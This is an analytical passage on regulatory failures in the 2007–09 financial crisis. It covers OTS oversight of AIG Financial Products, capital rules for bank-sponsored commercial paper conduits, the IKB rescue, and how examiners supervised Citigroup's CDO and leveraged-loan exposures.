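The OTS regulated savings banks, also known as thrifts. AIG came under its supervision by setting up a small one, AIG Federal Savings Bank, which opened in 2000 and had about 0.1% of the group's assets. Owning a thrift made AIG a "savings and loan holding company", and the OTS supervised such companies as a whole. Dinallo testified that AIG had in this way selected its own primary regulator (Insurance Journal, 2009). The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission complained more generally that letting firms choose their regulator had led to "a race to the weakest supervisor".

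European regulators deferred to the OTS as well. As with the investment banks, the European Union wanted to know that someone was supervising the whole group. In January 2007 the French bank regulator accepted OTS supervision as equivalent to European supervision. After that, British and other European regulators had no role at AIG Financial Products, which operated from London, except where its business affected Banque AIG. The decision gave the OTS no new powers and removed other supervisors who might have looked at the unit.

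The OTS did examine AIG Financial Products. In *Statement of Michael E. Finn on American International Group*, Finn (2010), one of the agency's regional directors, describes its record. The OTS began targeted reviews of AIG's businesses in 2004. In March 2006 it told AIG's board about weaknesses at the unit, including in stress testing, credit risk management and the documentation of complex deals. After another review in early 2007, it recommended that the unit reconsider its model assumptions because subprime mortgages were deteriorating. In March 2008 it downgraded its own rating of the group.

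Until then, the agency had mainly responded to problems at AIG Financial Products by recommending improvements. It was firmer with the savings bank. In June 2007 it took formal enforcement action over home loans that another AIG company had arranged for the bank, and made AIG set aside $128 million to help the borrowers.

OTS officials told the Congressional Oversight Panel that they had reviewed AIG's valuation models but had not grasped how complex the swaps were or how the collateral triggers could drain AIG's cash. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that even AIG's senior managers did not know the terms of the swaps. Finn adds that the rating agencies and AIG's auditor had generally accepted the assumptions in the model.

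### Could the OTS have stopped it?

At a Senate Banking Committee hearing in March 2009, the Federal Reserve's vice chairman, Donald Kohn, said that nobody had really supervised AIG Financial Products (*American International Group*, 2009). Scott Polakoff, the acting director of the OTS, interrupted to say that his agency had been responsible for it. He agreed with a senator that it would be wrong to call the unit unregulated. When another senator asked whether the regulatory structure or a lack of resources had kept the OTS from seeing the size of the problem, Polakoff said it was neither. He said the agency should have spotted the liquidity risk in 2004 and insisted on a plan to reduce it. In his written testimony, he also said that the OTS should have told AIG to stop selling the swaps before December 2005.

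Polakoff's evidence is hard to dismiss because the head of an agency rarely turns down the excuse that he lacked power. A year later Finn was more defensive. He stressed that Congress had designed the agency's powers to protect the savings bank, with which AIG Financial Products had never done business, and that the swaps were "not regulated by any authority".

The law supports parts of both accounts. The OTS could examine AIG's subsidiaries, and Polakoff claimed "absolute authority" to work with other regulators in assessing the group's risks. Ordering AIG to change was harder, because the agency needed reasonable cause to believe that the group's activities seriously threatened the savings bank before it could restrict them. It might have argued in 2005 that a collapse of AIG would threaten the bank, but AIG could have replied that the OTS need only seal off the bank, as it did in September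 2008. Finn also recommended that future supervisors of such groups have the power to set capital requirements for units like AIG Financial Products, which suggests that the OTS did not think it had that power. The Congressional Oversight Panel is inconsistent about the agency's powers. It concludes that the OTS had "the power and the duty" to make AIG curtail its risk, but elsewhere, citing a conversation with the agency's staff, it says the swaps were outside the agency's authority.

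### No rule for the contract, but a supervisor for the firm

No rule applied to the contract, but an agency did have power over the firm. That power was narrow, and the agency specialised in savings banks.

The OTS can plead ignorance less easily than officials who had no right to the data. Its examiners knew about the swaps and could have read the collateral terms. The rules permitted the risk, since none of them required capital for it.

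When the OTS wrote to AIG's board in March 2006, AIG had already stopped selling subprime swaps because it distrusted new mortgages, and had sold or promised about $80 billion of swaps on CDOs. The OTS could have used its discretion to ask how much cash AIG would owe if the insured securities fell by 20% and AIG lost its rating. On terms like those in the example above, the answer is $16 billion. The OTS needed no power over capital to ask this, and AIG would have had more than a year to hedge or line up cash before the first collateral calls came. The Congressional Oversight Panel doubts that the OTS, or even a better-organised set of regulators, would have prevented the build-up of risk that AIG's own managers failed to understand. That may be right, but the request would have been reasonable, since the OTS had already criticised the unit's stress testing.

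Extending the regulatory perimeter to the swaps would have helped only if the rules were strict enough. Capital of 8% on $72 billion of swaps would have been about $5.8 billion, less than a fifth of the collateral AIG had posted by the end of September 2008. An 8% requirement might still have deterred AIG from selling the swaps, since it would have had to hold $80 million against the $1 billion swap in the example to earn $1 million a year. With the 20% risk weight that Basel I gave to claims on banks, AIG would have needed only $16 million, and the swap might still have looked attractive.

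## Bank-sponsored conduits: risk moved across the line and back

Banks could also cut their capital requirements without AIG's help, by setting up a conduit to hold assets and promising to support it. No authority set capital requirements for the conduit, so it was outside the regulatory perimeter. But most of the sponsors were large commercial banks, and bank regulators decided how much capital those banks had to hold against the promise.

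### Goodhart's boundary problem

Goodhart (2008), in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation*, observes that a rule changes what regulated firms do only if it costs them something. Suppose a loan of 100 earns a profit of 1 a year. A bank that must hold 8 of capital against the loan earns 12.5% on that capital, while a firm outside the perimeter that holds only 2 earns 50%. The outside firm can therefore offer borrowers and investors better terms and still do well, so business moves to it.

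A longer version of the argument appears as an appendix to *The fundamental principles of financial regulation*, a set of post-crisis reform proposals. In a panic the flow reverses, as creditors of the unprotected firms move their money to where they expect the government to back it. This leads to forced sales, so a boundary can deepen the crash as well as feed the boom outside it.

Britain had been through this in 1973. Constraints on the main banks had left much property lending to "fringe banks" outside the controls. These banks collapsed when the property market did, and the Bank of England organised a rescue of the sounder ones. Parliament extended the perimeter to all banks in 1979.

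The fringe banks competed with the regulated banks, but a regulated bank can also open a connected business outside the regulatory perimeter. The appendix gives conduits as an example. If the bank has guaranteed that business, then in a panic the business's assets return to the bank, along with any losses on them.

### The capital behind a $10 billion conduit

A typical conduit's assets took three to five years to mature, but its commercial paper matured in 30 days or less. The buyers of the paper, mostly money market funds, wanted a bank to promise that they would be repaid. The two main forms of this promise were a credit guarantee, under which the bank paid off maturing paper whatever had happened to the assets, and a liquidity guarantee, under which it paid only if the assets were not in default.

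The distinction greatly affected banks' capital requirements but made little difference to investors. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) explains that banks defined default by slow-moving indicators, such as a delinquency rate or a downgrade below investment grade. The commercial paper came due within weeks, so investors could almost always be repaid before the assets counted as in default.

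American regulators calculated the capital required for a guarantee as 8% × w × c × E, where E is the amount guaranteed, w is the risk weight of the assets, and c is a conversion factor, the share of the guarantee that the rules treated as a loan. For a conduit with $10 billion of assets, the results were as follows.

| How the bank carries the risk | Conversion factor | Capital at a 100% risk weight ($m) | Capital at a 20% risk weight, for AAA securities ($m) |
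|---|---|---|---|
| Assets on its balance sheet | None needed | 800 | 160 |
| Full credit guarantee | 100% | 800 | 160 |
| Liquidity guarantee of more than one year | 50% | 400 | 80 |
| Liquidity guarantee of up to one year, before September 2004 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| The same guarantee from 30 September 2004 | 10% | 80 | 16 |

In the last row, $16 million of capital supports $10 billion of securities, a ratio of 625 to 1. Many banks needed more capital because they also guaranteed the first 5–10% of credit losses. With a 10% credit guarantee, the bank in the 100% column would need $80 million for that guarantee and $72 million for the liquidity guarantee on the rest. The total of $152 million is still less than a fifth of what the same assets would have required on the balance sheet.

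### How regulators arrived at 10%

The 10% factor was a compromise that followed the 2001 bankruptcy of Enron, an energy company that had hidden debts in off-balance-sheet vehicles. The body that sets American accounting standards responded to the bankruptcy by requiring many banks to put their conduits on their balance sheets. Without a change in the capital rules, those banks would then have had to hold full capital against the conduits' assets.

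Four agencies prevented that in July 2004: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the OTS. Their joint rule, *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2004), let banks permanently exclude conduit assets from risk-weighted assets, even when accountants counted them as the bank's own. In return, banks had to hold some capital against short-term liquidity guarantees for the first time. Asset Securitization Report's trade article *abcp how eligible is your liquidity* had already called the draft a "landmark relief package".

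The agencies had first proposed a factor of 20%. Seven commenters said this was too high, given how little banks had lost on such guarantees, and six of them suggested 5–10%. One warned that American banks would lose business to foreign banks and to lenders outside banking. The agencies generally agreed, and added that 10% was closer to the capital banks themselves set aside for this risk. The warning about competition involves both Goodhart's boundary and the border between countries with different rules. *Border problems* (Goodhart and Lastra 2010) discusses the two together. Here the threat of losing business helped weaken the rule before it took effect.

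As a second safeguard, American banks had to meet a leverage ratio, which compares their Tier 1 capital (mainly shareholders' equity) with total assets and ignores risk weights. The agencies refused a request to leave conduits out of the ratio. But under the accounting standard, a bank could take a conduit off its balance sheet by selling only the conduit's expected loss. Expected loss is the chance of default multiplied by the loss if it happens, and for highly rated assets it was tiny. According to an estimate that Acharya and colleagues cite, the notes that banks sold for this purpose came to about 0.1% of conduit assets.

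For the $10 billion conduit, that is $10 million of notes. If the assets later lost 5% of their value, the buyer of the notes would lose $10 million and the bank might have to cover the other $490 million. Most large American sponsors restructured conduits in this way. By 2004 Bank of America had $45.4 billion of conduits off its balance sheet and $7.7 billion on it.

### Who set up conduits, and why

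Acharya and colleagues collected rating reports on all 938 conduits that Moody's rated between 2001 and 2009. At the start of 2007, 301 conduits had $1.24 trillion of commercial paper outstanding, 61% of it under liquidity guarantees and 13% under credit guarantees. Commercial banks sponsored 74% of the total. Investment banks, which did not face the same capital rules, sponsored less than 1%, although some sold guarantees to other sponsors.

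This pattern suggests that banks used conduits to avoid capital requirements. To test the idea, the researchers compared 126 large American and European banks from 2000 to 2006. Banks with less equity relative to their total assets sponsored more paper with liquidity guarantees. They did not sponsor more paper with credit guarantees, which exposed the bank to nearly the same risk but saved no capital. A general preference for conduits does not easily explain that difference.

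The result depends on how capital is measured. The relationship is weak and not statistically significant with the official ratio of Tier 1 capital to risk-weighted assets. The researchers reply that banks used conduits to keep that ratio up, so a bank short of capital might not have a low ratio. That is plausible, but it also makes the official ratio a poor test of their theory.

The timing of the market's growth provides some further evidence. The market stopped growing in late 2001, when the accounting review began, and began growing rapidly again after the 2004 rule. Commercial banks' liquidity-guaranteed paper rose from $500 billion in September 2004 to $900 billion in July 2007. The rule introduced a capital charge where there had been none, but it also removed the prospect of a full charge, which banks had been facing. The housing boom may also explain part of the growth, although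 other types of sponsor did not increase their use of liquidity guarantees.

The profits were thin enough for capital requirements to matter. Deutsche Bank earned €6 million in fees on €6.3 billion of commitments, and Bank of New York Mellon earned $3 million on $3.2 billion, both about 0.1% a year. Acharya and colleagues assume that shareholders want a return 5 percentage points higher than short-term lenders do, so full capital of 8% would cost 0.4% of assets a year. On the $10 billion conduit, the bank would earn $10 million a year and pay $40 million for the capital. Under the 2004 rule it would pay only $4 million. They conclude that full requirements would probably have discouraged banks from setting up conduits.

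That conclusion assumes a 100% risk weight. If the conduit held only AAA securities with a 20% weight, full capital would be $160 million and cost $8 million a year, leaving the bank $2 million ahead. So for the securities that did the most damage, removing the discount on liquidity guarantees might not have been enough unless regulators also raised the risk weight.

### The run of August 2007

In July 2007 asset-backed commercial paper was the largest money market instrument in the United States, at $1.3 trillion, ahead of Treasury bills at about $940 billion. When BNP Paribas froze three funds on 9 August, the interest conduits paid on overnight paper jumped from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points above the Federal Reserve's target rate within a day. By December investors had cut their holdings to $833 billion, and the average maturity of the remaining paper had fallen from 32 days to 15.

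The run also showed that investors regarded a liquidity guarantee as protection against credit losses, even though the capital rules largely did not. Acharya and colleagues used records of 777,758 sales of paper to follow individual conduits. Those with liquidity guarantees kept their funding about as well as those with credit guarantees. Conduits that could delay repayment by up to about 60 days gave investors less protection, as did structured investment vehicles (SIVs), which also issued longer-term debt that the sponsor did not insure. Paper outstanding at both types fell by roughly half relative to conduits with liquidity guarantees.

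No conduit with a liquidity or credit guarantee had defaulted by December 2008. Even including conduits with weaker arrangements, investors were repaid in full on 97.5% of the commercial paper outstanding when the run began. Sponsors therefore bore most of the losses on the assets, with estimated losses of $68 billion to $204 billion for sponsors and $1.7 billion to $5.2 billion for investors. These totals are much less certain than the split between banks and investors, because most banks did not publish their actual losses and the estimates assume that the assets lost 5% or 15% of their value. State Street, which did report a loss on its conduits, appears to have lost over 20%.

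Bank shareholders reacted at once. Between 8 and 10 August, a bank whose conduits were as large as its equity had a share return about 1.1 percentage points lower than a similar bank with none. There was no such relationship in the previous seven months.

### IKB

IKB Deutsche Industriebank, a German bank that lent to companies, got into trouble ten days before the BNP Paribas announcement. It managed a conduit called Rhineland Funding, which had $16.7 billion of paper outstanding at the start of 2007. About 95% of Rhineland's assets were CDOs and similar securities backed by corporate loans, mainly American and rated AAA. According to the New Bagehot Project's *Ad Hoc Capital Injections*, IKB had promised Rhineland €8.1 billion of liquidity and given it another €1.2 billion of indirect protection.

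On 20 July IKB published results that played down its exposure to subprime mortgages and stressed its investments in corporate loans, as American Banker's *AT A GLANCE* recounts. Within days, other banks stopped lending to it because they doubted it could support Rhineland. The head of BaFin, the German financial supervisor, spent the following weekend arranging a rescue with the finance minister, the German banks' association and KfW, a state-owned development bank that was IKB's main shareholder.

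IKB (2007) announced KfW's support on 30 July, describing Rhineland's funding as threatened and reporting that few of the underlying loans had defaulted. The run on IKB had thus begun before many of the conduit's assets defaulted, much as AIG faced collateral calls before the CDOs it had insured defaulted.

KfW took over the €8.1 billion promise. GlobalCapital's *Fire brigade called to IKB but losses hidden in smoke* reports that dealers sold $1.55 billion of Rhineland's paper in the following week, although only $474 million was due to mature. Rhineland's assets had not changed, but a bank with an explicit state guarantee now backed them. DW puts the support from KfW and three banking associations at up to €9 billion. That support ended in August 2008 with the sale of IKB to Lone Star, an American investor.

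At a 100% risk weight, full capital for the €8.1 billion promise would have been about €650 million. That would not have covered losses on the scale the rescuers feared, but it might have led IKB to build a smaller conduit. Most European countries required no capital for short-term liquidity guarantees before they adopted the Basel II standards. Basel II raised the conversion factor to 20%, but European banks were still adopting the new standards when the run began.

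### Spain and Portugal

Spain and Portugal required a bank to hold as much capital for assets in a conduit as for assets on its own balance sheet. Acharya and colleagues report that Spanish and Portuguese banks did not sponsor conduits. Both countries applied the requirement to their banks and left the conduits themselves outside the regulatory perimeter.

Two countries are a small sample, and the Spanish supervisor was unusual in other ways. It made banks set aside more for loan losses in good years. *The fundamental principles of financial regulation* singles out this policy for praise and observes that Spanish banks had so far come through the turmoil fairly well despite an enormous construction boom. Many Spanish savings banks later failed or needed rescue, however, because of property loans on their own balance sheets. The rule on conduits closed off one way of taking too much risk,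 but it could not make banks careful with the loans they kept.

Investors who wanted conduit paper could buy it from German or British sponsors, so the Spanish figures do not show that the business disappeared either. The boundary argument predicts this, and *The fundamental principles of financial regulation* does not regard it as a failure. When foreign banks financed Canary Wharf, a huge London office development, British regulators were relieved that their own banks had not. A supervisor achieves a good deal by keeping a dangerous business out of the banks that the country cannot do without, even if others take it on.

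### What bank supervisors could have changed

Nobody supervised conduits as firms, but bank regulators had full legal power over the sponsors' guarantees. They used that power in 2004 to set the discount, and Spanish regulators used similar power to refuse one. This makes conduits weaker evidence for the perimeter explanation than Bear Stearns, whose supervisor depended on the firm's consent.

The evidence on what officials knew is more mixed. *The fundamental principles of financial regulation* says that banks' reliance on such vehicles seems to have taken many supervisors "largely unawares" in 2007, and that it should not have. The American agencies had less excuse than most, because in 2004 they wrote that a liquidity guarantee exposed a bank to credit risk no matter how short its term. They also believed that banks usually bought rated assets from conduits for more than the market price,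 which they called "equivalent to credit enhancement".

The agencies responded by applying the full conversion factor if a guarantee allowed the bank to buy assets rated below investment grade. That test relied on ratings, and in 2007 prices collapsed while many ratings were still high. The agencies described the guarantees as covering mismatches in the timing of payments or trouble in one pool of assets. They still judged sponsors' exposure to be limited, and their explanation of the rule did not consider what would happen if investors abandoned conduits in general.

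The rules permitted the risk and made it profitable. An examiner who disliked it would have had to argue against a treatment his own agency had just approved. Even so, some exposures were large enough to justify demanding more than the minimum. ABN Amro, a Dutch bank, sponsored $68.6 billion of conduit paper on Tier 1 capital of $31.2 billion, while Citigroup's conduits were about as large as its Tier 1 capital. At Sachsen Landesbank, a German state-owned bank that needed a rescue in August 2007, the paper came to more than nine times Tier 1 capital. Its supervisors could have asked how it would pay if investors stopped buying the paper, even without foreseeing a fall in American house prices.

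## Citigroup: resident examiners and unused powers

Citigroup had far more officials watching it than Bear Stearns or AIG did. From 2005 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, kept about 50 examiners inside Citibank, the group's main bank. The SEC used half as many people to supervise all five big investment banks. The Federal Reserve had its own team on site. Yet Citigroup needed three government rescues, and only Fannie Mae recorded larger write-downs and credit losses in the crisis.

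### Who supervised which part

Citigroup was a holding company with more than 2,000 subsidiaries. According to its *Form 10-K* for 2007, it had more than 200 million customer accounts and did business in more than 100 countries. Different authorities supervised different parts of it, as the OCC (2010) explained to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

| Part of Citigroup | Role in the losses | Main supervisor |
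|---|---|---|
| Citigroup Inc. | Holding company for the whole group | Federal Reserve |
| Citibank | Guaranteed CDO paper; its London branch created CDOs from credit derivatives | OCC |
| Citigroup Global Markets, Inc. | American broker-dealer that assembled CDOs from mortgage securities | SEC |
| Citigroup North America | Booked most of the loans for corporate buyouts | Federal Reserve |
| CitiFinancial | Made subprime loans | Federal Reserve and the states |

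If Citibank ignored its examiners' written criticisms, the OCC could take formal enforcement action. In 2003 it had put Citibank under a formal agreement for helping Enron and other companies keep debt off their financial statements. It had also obtained a promise from Citigroup to keep Citibank's capital well above the legal minimum. The Federal Reserve could fine Citigroup, order it to stop a practice or refuse to let it buy other firms. The SEC had the lightest presence, examining Citigroup's American broker-dealer once every three years, most recently in 2005.

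### The ban on large acquisitions

Citigroup had a series of scandals between 2000 and 2004, including its dealings with Enron and serious legal violations at its private bank in Japan. In March 2005 the Federal Reserve told Citigroup to make no more large acquisitions until it had improved its legal compliance. In *Citigroup*, a case study of the bank's managers and regulators, Arthur Wilmarth argues that this was the only meaningful constraint regulators placed on the group before it collapsed.

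The Federal Reserve lifted the ban in April 2006. Its staff had recommended this in February, citing "substantial improvements" in Citigroup's controls, although they admitted that many of the new procedures had not yet been shown to work. The OCC's examiners agreed. Citigroup then bought banks and securities firms abroad, an American electronic trading firm and a hedge fund. By the end of September 2007 its balance sheet had reached $2.36 trillion, up 58% in two and a half years.

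Keeping the ban would probably not have prevented the worst losses, though Wilmarth calls lifting it misguided. The ban stopped Citigroup from buying other firms but not from expanding its existing businesses. The two and a half years of growth began at about the same time as the ban, so some of it took place while the ban was in force. Early in 2005 Citigroup's chief executive, Charles Prince, and Robert Rubin, a former Treasury secretary who chaired the board's executive committee, persuaded the board to take more risk in trading. Citigroup underwrote $7 billion of CDOs in 2004, $18.5 billion in 2005 and $36.6 billion in 2006.

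Citigroup also expanded its lending for leveraged buyouts, in which investors buy a company mostly with borrowed money. It promised the loans first and expected to sell them to other lenders later, and the loans it had promised but not yet sold made up its pipeline. According to the OCC's *Supervisory Letter 2008-05* (2008), managers raised the limit on the whole pipeline from $35 billion in June 2005 to $50 billion in September 2006 and $100 billion in March 2007, by which time leveraged loans could take up all of it. They also raised the limit for some of the riskiest loans from $8 billion to $20 billion, although they knew lending standards were slipping. The 2003 agreement was still in force when they began raising the limits, but it did not cover this business.

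In June 2007, over dinner with Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson, Prince asked whether regulators could order banks not to take such risks. Two weeks later he told the *Financial Times* that Citigroup was "still dancing". He seems to have feared losing business if Citigroup pulled back alone, a problem that an order to all the big banks could have solved. By September the market for buyout loans had largely shut down, and Citigroup was committed to lending $69 billion.

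### How the safest slices could lose everything

Citigroup's subprime losses came largely from super-senior tranches. The protection beneath these tranches was weaker than it looked because the underlying assets were themselves slices of mortgage securities.

Suppose a pool of mortgages is worth 100. The bottom slice takes the first 5 of losses, the middle slice takes the next 15, and the senior slice takes the rest. Few investors wanted the middle slices, so banks bundled those from many pools into a CDO and divided it again, typically getting AAA ratings for about the top 80%. The table shows what happens if every pool suffers the same loss.

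| Loss on each mortgage pool | Loss on its middle slice of 15 | Share of the CDO lost | Share of the CDO's top slice lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 3 | 20% | 0% |
| 11 | 6 | 40% | 25% |
| 14 | 9 | 60% | 50% |
| 20 | 15 | 100% | 100% |

In the last row, the senior slice of each mortgage pool is still intact, but the AAA slice of the CDO has lost everything. The rating agencies assumed that the pools were diverse enough not to go bad together, but a nationwide fall in house prices could make many of them do so.

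### From liquidity guarantees to $55 billion of exposure

From 2003 to 2006, Citigroup sold $25 billion of super-senior tranches to conduits. Citibank backed the conduits' commercial paper with guarantees, which bankers called "liquidity puts". If Citibank had to honour them, it would in effect own the tranches.

In 2006 Citibank's treasury department refused to provide more of these guarantees. The CDO traders responded by keeping tranches they could not sell at a good price, and by September 2007 they held $18 billion of them. The London traders increased their holdings in 2006 and early 2007, reportedly after managers had capped the New York business. New York had a limit on super-senior tranches, but London had none.

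Citigroup's super-senior exposure therefore came to $43 billion. The bank also held almost $12 billion of subprime mortgages and securities that it had meant to put into new CDOs, which brought the total to about $55 billion.

Citigroup had also set up seven structured investment vehicles (SIVs). It had no contractual duty to support them, but in December 2007 it took responsibility for $58 billion of their debts because it feared a default would damage its reputation. Mortgage securities and CDOs made up only about 13% of the vehicles' assets.

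### Losses and rescues

Citigroup disclosed the $55 billion on 4 November 2007 and estimated losses of up to $11 billion on it. Between June 2007 and March 2010 it recorded $130.4 billion of write-downs and credit losses, according to figures Wilmarth cites. A *Financial Times* article reposted by The Shareholder Forum (2011) puts the losses at more than $50 billion, largely from CDOs. The $130.4 billion also includes losses on ordinary lending. Citigroup's other income offset a large part of the losses, so its net losses from late 2007 to the end of 2009 were almost $40 billion.

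The Treasury invested $25 billion in Citigroup in October 2008, as part of its plan for nine large banks. Citigroup's shares still fell from $13.99 to $3.77 in less than three weeks in November. The Treasury then invested another $20 billion and, with the FDIC and the New York Fed, agreed to protect Citigroup against heavy losses on a pool of about $300 billion of assets. Citigroup would bear the first $39.5 billion of losses and 10% of anything beyond that. In *Letter from Ben Bernanke to Christopher J Dodd*, Bernanke (2008) reported that the Federal Reserve's board had voted unanimously to provide further financing for the pool if necessary.

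In February 2009 the government announced a third rescue of Citigroup. It exchanged $25 billion of its preferred shares for common stock, which absorbs losses first, and ended up owning about a third of the company. Emergency loans from the Federal Reserve had peaked at $99.5 billion a month earlier.

### What examiners wrote before the losses

Examiners had criticised the businesses that later lost heavily. In January 2005 the OCC wrote that growth in Citigroup's CDO business had "taken precedence over risk management and internal control". *Citibank London Correlation Book October November 2005* (2005) records that examiners found weak controls in London that autumn. They also noted that since the spring Citigroup had been booking CDOs created from credit derivatives in Citibank itself, although its risk managers did not track risk separately for each legal entity.

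In December 2005 the OCC complained that Citibank's trading in credit derivatives had grown far faster than the controls on it, and said it was considering limits on the bank's future business. Wilmarth says the agency took no effective action, but the OCC says Citigroup curtailed the trading and replaced managers. Even if the OCC is right, the response did not last. By early 2007 its examiners judged the risk on a London trading desk to be high and found the desk's subprime exposure already considerable.

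Officials had meanwhile given Citigroup favourable assessments. Federal Reserve staff expressed confidence in its controls in their February 2006 memo, two months after the OCC's complaint. The OCC regarded the liquidity guarantees as low-risk because they had high credit ratings and resembled guarantees that had caused little trouble. It lowered its rating of Citibank's capital at the end of 2006 because capital was shrinking relative to total assets, but the two agencies did not downgrade Citigroup and Citibank to "less than satisfactory" overall until April 2008.

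Before the summer of 2007, the examiners apparently never asked how much Citigroup could lose on its super-senior tranches. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the OCC had reviewed the tranches and the guarantees for compliance with the 2003 agreement but had not examined their risks. The OCC says it learned how serious the exposure was from Citigroup's treasury department in August 2007, when Citibank had to honour the guarantees.

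### What they wrote afterwards

The OCC's letter of February 2008 was far harsher. Its examiners found that independent risk managers had not restrained any of the main problem businesses. When traders in London asked for higher limits, the risk managers gave way because senior managers supported the traders. Directors had heard throughout 2007 that Citigroup had much less subprime exposure than its rivals, but the figures they received covered the consumer bank and left out the investment bank's CDOs.

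The New York Fed reached similar conclusions in its report on 2007. It found that risk managers had too little standing to limit what the business units did, and that Citigroup had not considered the possible cost of supporting its SIVs until they were close to default. Citigroup received the New York Fed's annual findings for 2006 in April 2007 and those for 2007 in April 2008 (Freier 2008, *FRB Email Re Question on Citi COIC matter*), five months after it had disclosed its losses.

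Much of the later criticism repeated earlier findings. In 2005 examiners saw that particular trading businesses were putting profits ahead of controls, and asked managers to correct it. In 2008 they described the same weakness across the whole company and traced it to pressure for short-term earnings. They could have looked for this wider pattern earlier, since they had records from several businesses and had been overseeing Citigroup's corrective work after the scandals.

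The Federal Reserve also had early evidence of problems in its own supervision. Its *New York Operations Review* (2005) found that monthly reports at the New York Fed did not consistently update examiners' plans and assessments of risk. In 2009 the Board concluded that the New York Fed's supervision of Citigroup had been "less than effective", in part because staff had not checked thoroughly whether Citigroup had fixed the problems they had raised.

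Geithner ran the New York Fed from 2003 to 2009. He considered a lack of regulatory powers a principal cause of the crisis, but he told the Inquiry Commission in May 2010 that the New York Fed had not done enough about Citigroup "with the authority we had".

### Could a supervisor have seen the risk?

Rubin said in 2008 that he knew of nobody who had foreseen a "perfect storm". Citigroup's managers had not prepared for one. Its chief risk officer thought house prices would have to fall by 30% nationwide before the CDOs caused trouble. Prince told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that a multibillion-dollar position in highly rated mortgage securities would "not in any way have excited my attention". The examiners also had poor information, since the risk reports they had seen earlier in 2007 showed much smaller exposures than Citigroup reported late that year.

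But by 2006 a number of analysts and investors had worked out that a fall of just 4% in national house prices could start to cause losses on AAA tranches of CDOs. Citibank's treasury department became wary enough that year to stop issuing guarantees. The OCC's *2008 Annual Report* (2008) claims that the agency had anticipated many of the industry's problems. If so, the OCC can hardly argue that nobody could have anticipated the problems at Citigroup.

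In June 2007 Citigroup told SEC examiners about the $43 billion and said it was leaving this amount out of its published subprime exposure because it considered a default extremely unlikely. The SEC did not make Citigroup correct the omission. Prince and Rubin said they first heard of the $43 billion in September, which would mean SEC officials knew about it before the chief executive did. The SEC later alleged that Citigroup's senior management had known by April.

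Supervisors could have seen that the guarantees could be dangerous without predicting the housing market. The $25 billion of guarantees equaled about 35% of Citibank's equity capital, which the OCC knew was $72 billion at the end of 2006. Examiners could have asked which assets backed the guarantees and how much Citibank would lose if investors stopped buying the paper. The best time to ask was in 2005 or 2006, because by early 2007, when examiners looked closely at the London desk, Citigroup already held most of the risk and would have struggled to sell it.

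### Was Citigroup too complex to supervise?

Wilmarth argues that Citigroup had become too big and complex for anyone to manage or regulate effectively. Its businesses ran on dozens of computer systems that could not exchange data. In November 2008 the FDIC, which insured Citibank's deposits, could not tell which operations belonged to the bank and which to other parts of the group. The OCC described one of the group's London companies both as a Citibank subsidiary that the OCC supervised and as an affiliate outside the bank.

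But some people inside Citigroup understood the risk despite the company's complexity. The OCC's examiners found that the mortgage trading desk had the experience to manage its subprime holdings and escaped significant losses. Citigroup also hired an outside company, Clayton Holdings, to check mortgages before it turned them into securities. Between January 2006 and June 2007, Clayton rejected 42% of the mortgages it reviewed, and Citigroup accepted nearly a third of the rejected loans anyway. Examiners who asked for these results would have learned a good deal about the mortgages without understanding the whole company.

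Wilmarth also thinks regulators would have found the risks if they had tested samples of Citigroup's actual transactions, though this is in some tension with his claim about complexity. Thomas Hoenig, the FDIC's vice chairman, argued in 2012 that regulators could afford to do this even at the largest banks, although some industry consultants were sceptical.

Richard Spillenkothen, who directed bank supervision at the Federal Reserve's board from 1991 to 2006, gave the Inquiry Commission an explanation of why examiners did so little testing. He said supervisors of large banks had moved away from full examinations and relied more on reviewing the banks' risk models and procedures. They also strongly believed that markets would correct themselves and that a bank's trading partners would restrain it better than officials could. Spillenkothen blamed this partly on the beliefs of Alan Greenspan,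 the Federal Reserve's chairman until 2006. He had an interest in stressing Greenspan's influence, but he was also criticising a system he had run himself.

Other evidence supports him. Greenspan told Congress in 1997 that the Federal Reserve was moving towards less transaction testing and more reliance on auditors. In a May 2007 speech, Geithner said he saw little prospect that supervisors could identify concentrations of exposure to particular risks, and six months later Citigroup disclosed such a concentration.

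Examiners also found it hard to stand up to the banks. A 2009 review by the New York Fed concluded that its on-site staff were too deferential to managers and depended on their goodwill for information. One examiner reported seeing colleagues begin to side with the bank within three weeks. Wilmarth adds that the OCC lived on fees from the banks it supervised, and that Geithner was close to several Citigroup executives. These connections may have made officials more reluctant to act, but they do not prove that any particular decision was a favour to Citigroup.

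### How much came from outside the perimeter?

The OCC argues that most of the CDO and leveraged-loan business took place in companies it did not supervise. In 2008 Citigroup's national banks lost $6.3 billion and the rest of the group lost $21.4 billion. But the SEC or the Federal Reserve supervised the companies that ran most of this business, so those companies were still inside the regulatory perimeter. Citigroup also had some choice over which company held the deals. When Citigroup North America ran short of capital and cash for its leveraged loans in 2007, managers moved new deals onto Citibank's balance sheet.

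Legal limits did restrict the OCC's examination of the broker-dealer and other affiliates, so its examiners had no direct knowledge of the mortgages in the New York CDOs. The Federal Reserve oversaw the whole group, but the 1999 law required it to defer to other agencies where it could. These restrictions divided responsibility among agencies that were all already supervising Citigroup, and widening the regulatory perimeter would not have removed the restrictions.

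The conduits that bought the CDO tranches were outside bank regulation and accounted for $25 billion of the $55 billion in exposure Citigroup disclosed. But the losses reached Citigroup mainly through Citibank's guarantees. The OCC could have objected to those guarantees or asked for more capital than the lenient rules required.

The SIVs fit the perimeter explanation better, because Citigroup supported them without having promised to, but they seem to have caused a smaller part of the losses. The original list of assets considered for a government guarantee in November 2008 included SIV assets that Citigroup had written down by $3.8 billion. It had written down the listed CDO assets by $11.2 billion, the subprime and similar mortgages awaiting securitisation by $12.1 billion, and the leveraged loans by $5.8 billion. These figures cover only assets that Citigroup still held and proposed to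 include, so they give only a rough idea of the proportions.

Citibank comfortably met the capital rules. At the end of 2006 its main risk-based capital ratio was 8.3%, above the 6% a bank needed to be classed as well capitalised. The bank passed capital above an agreed range up to Citigroup, which could use it elsewhere in the group. The OCC made Citigroup put capital back into the bank in 2008 and 2009. The OCC could have pressed Citibank to keep more of its capital in 2006, when OCC examiners were already worried about the bank's falling leverage ratio.

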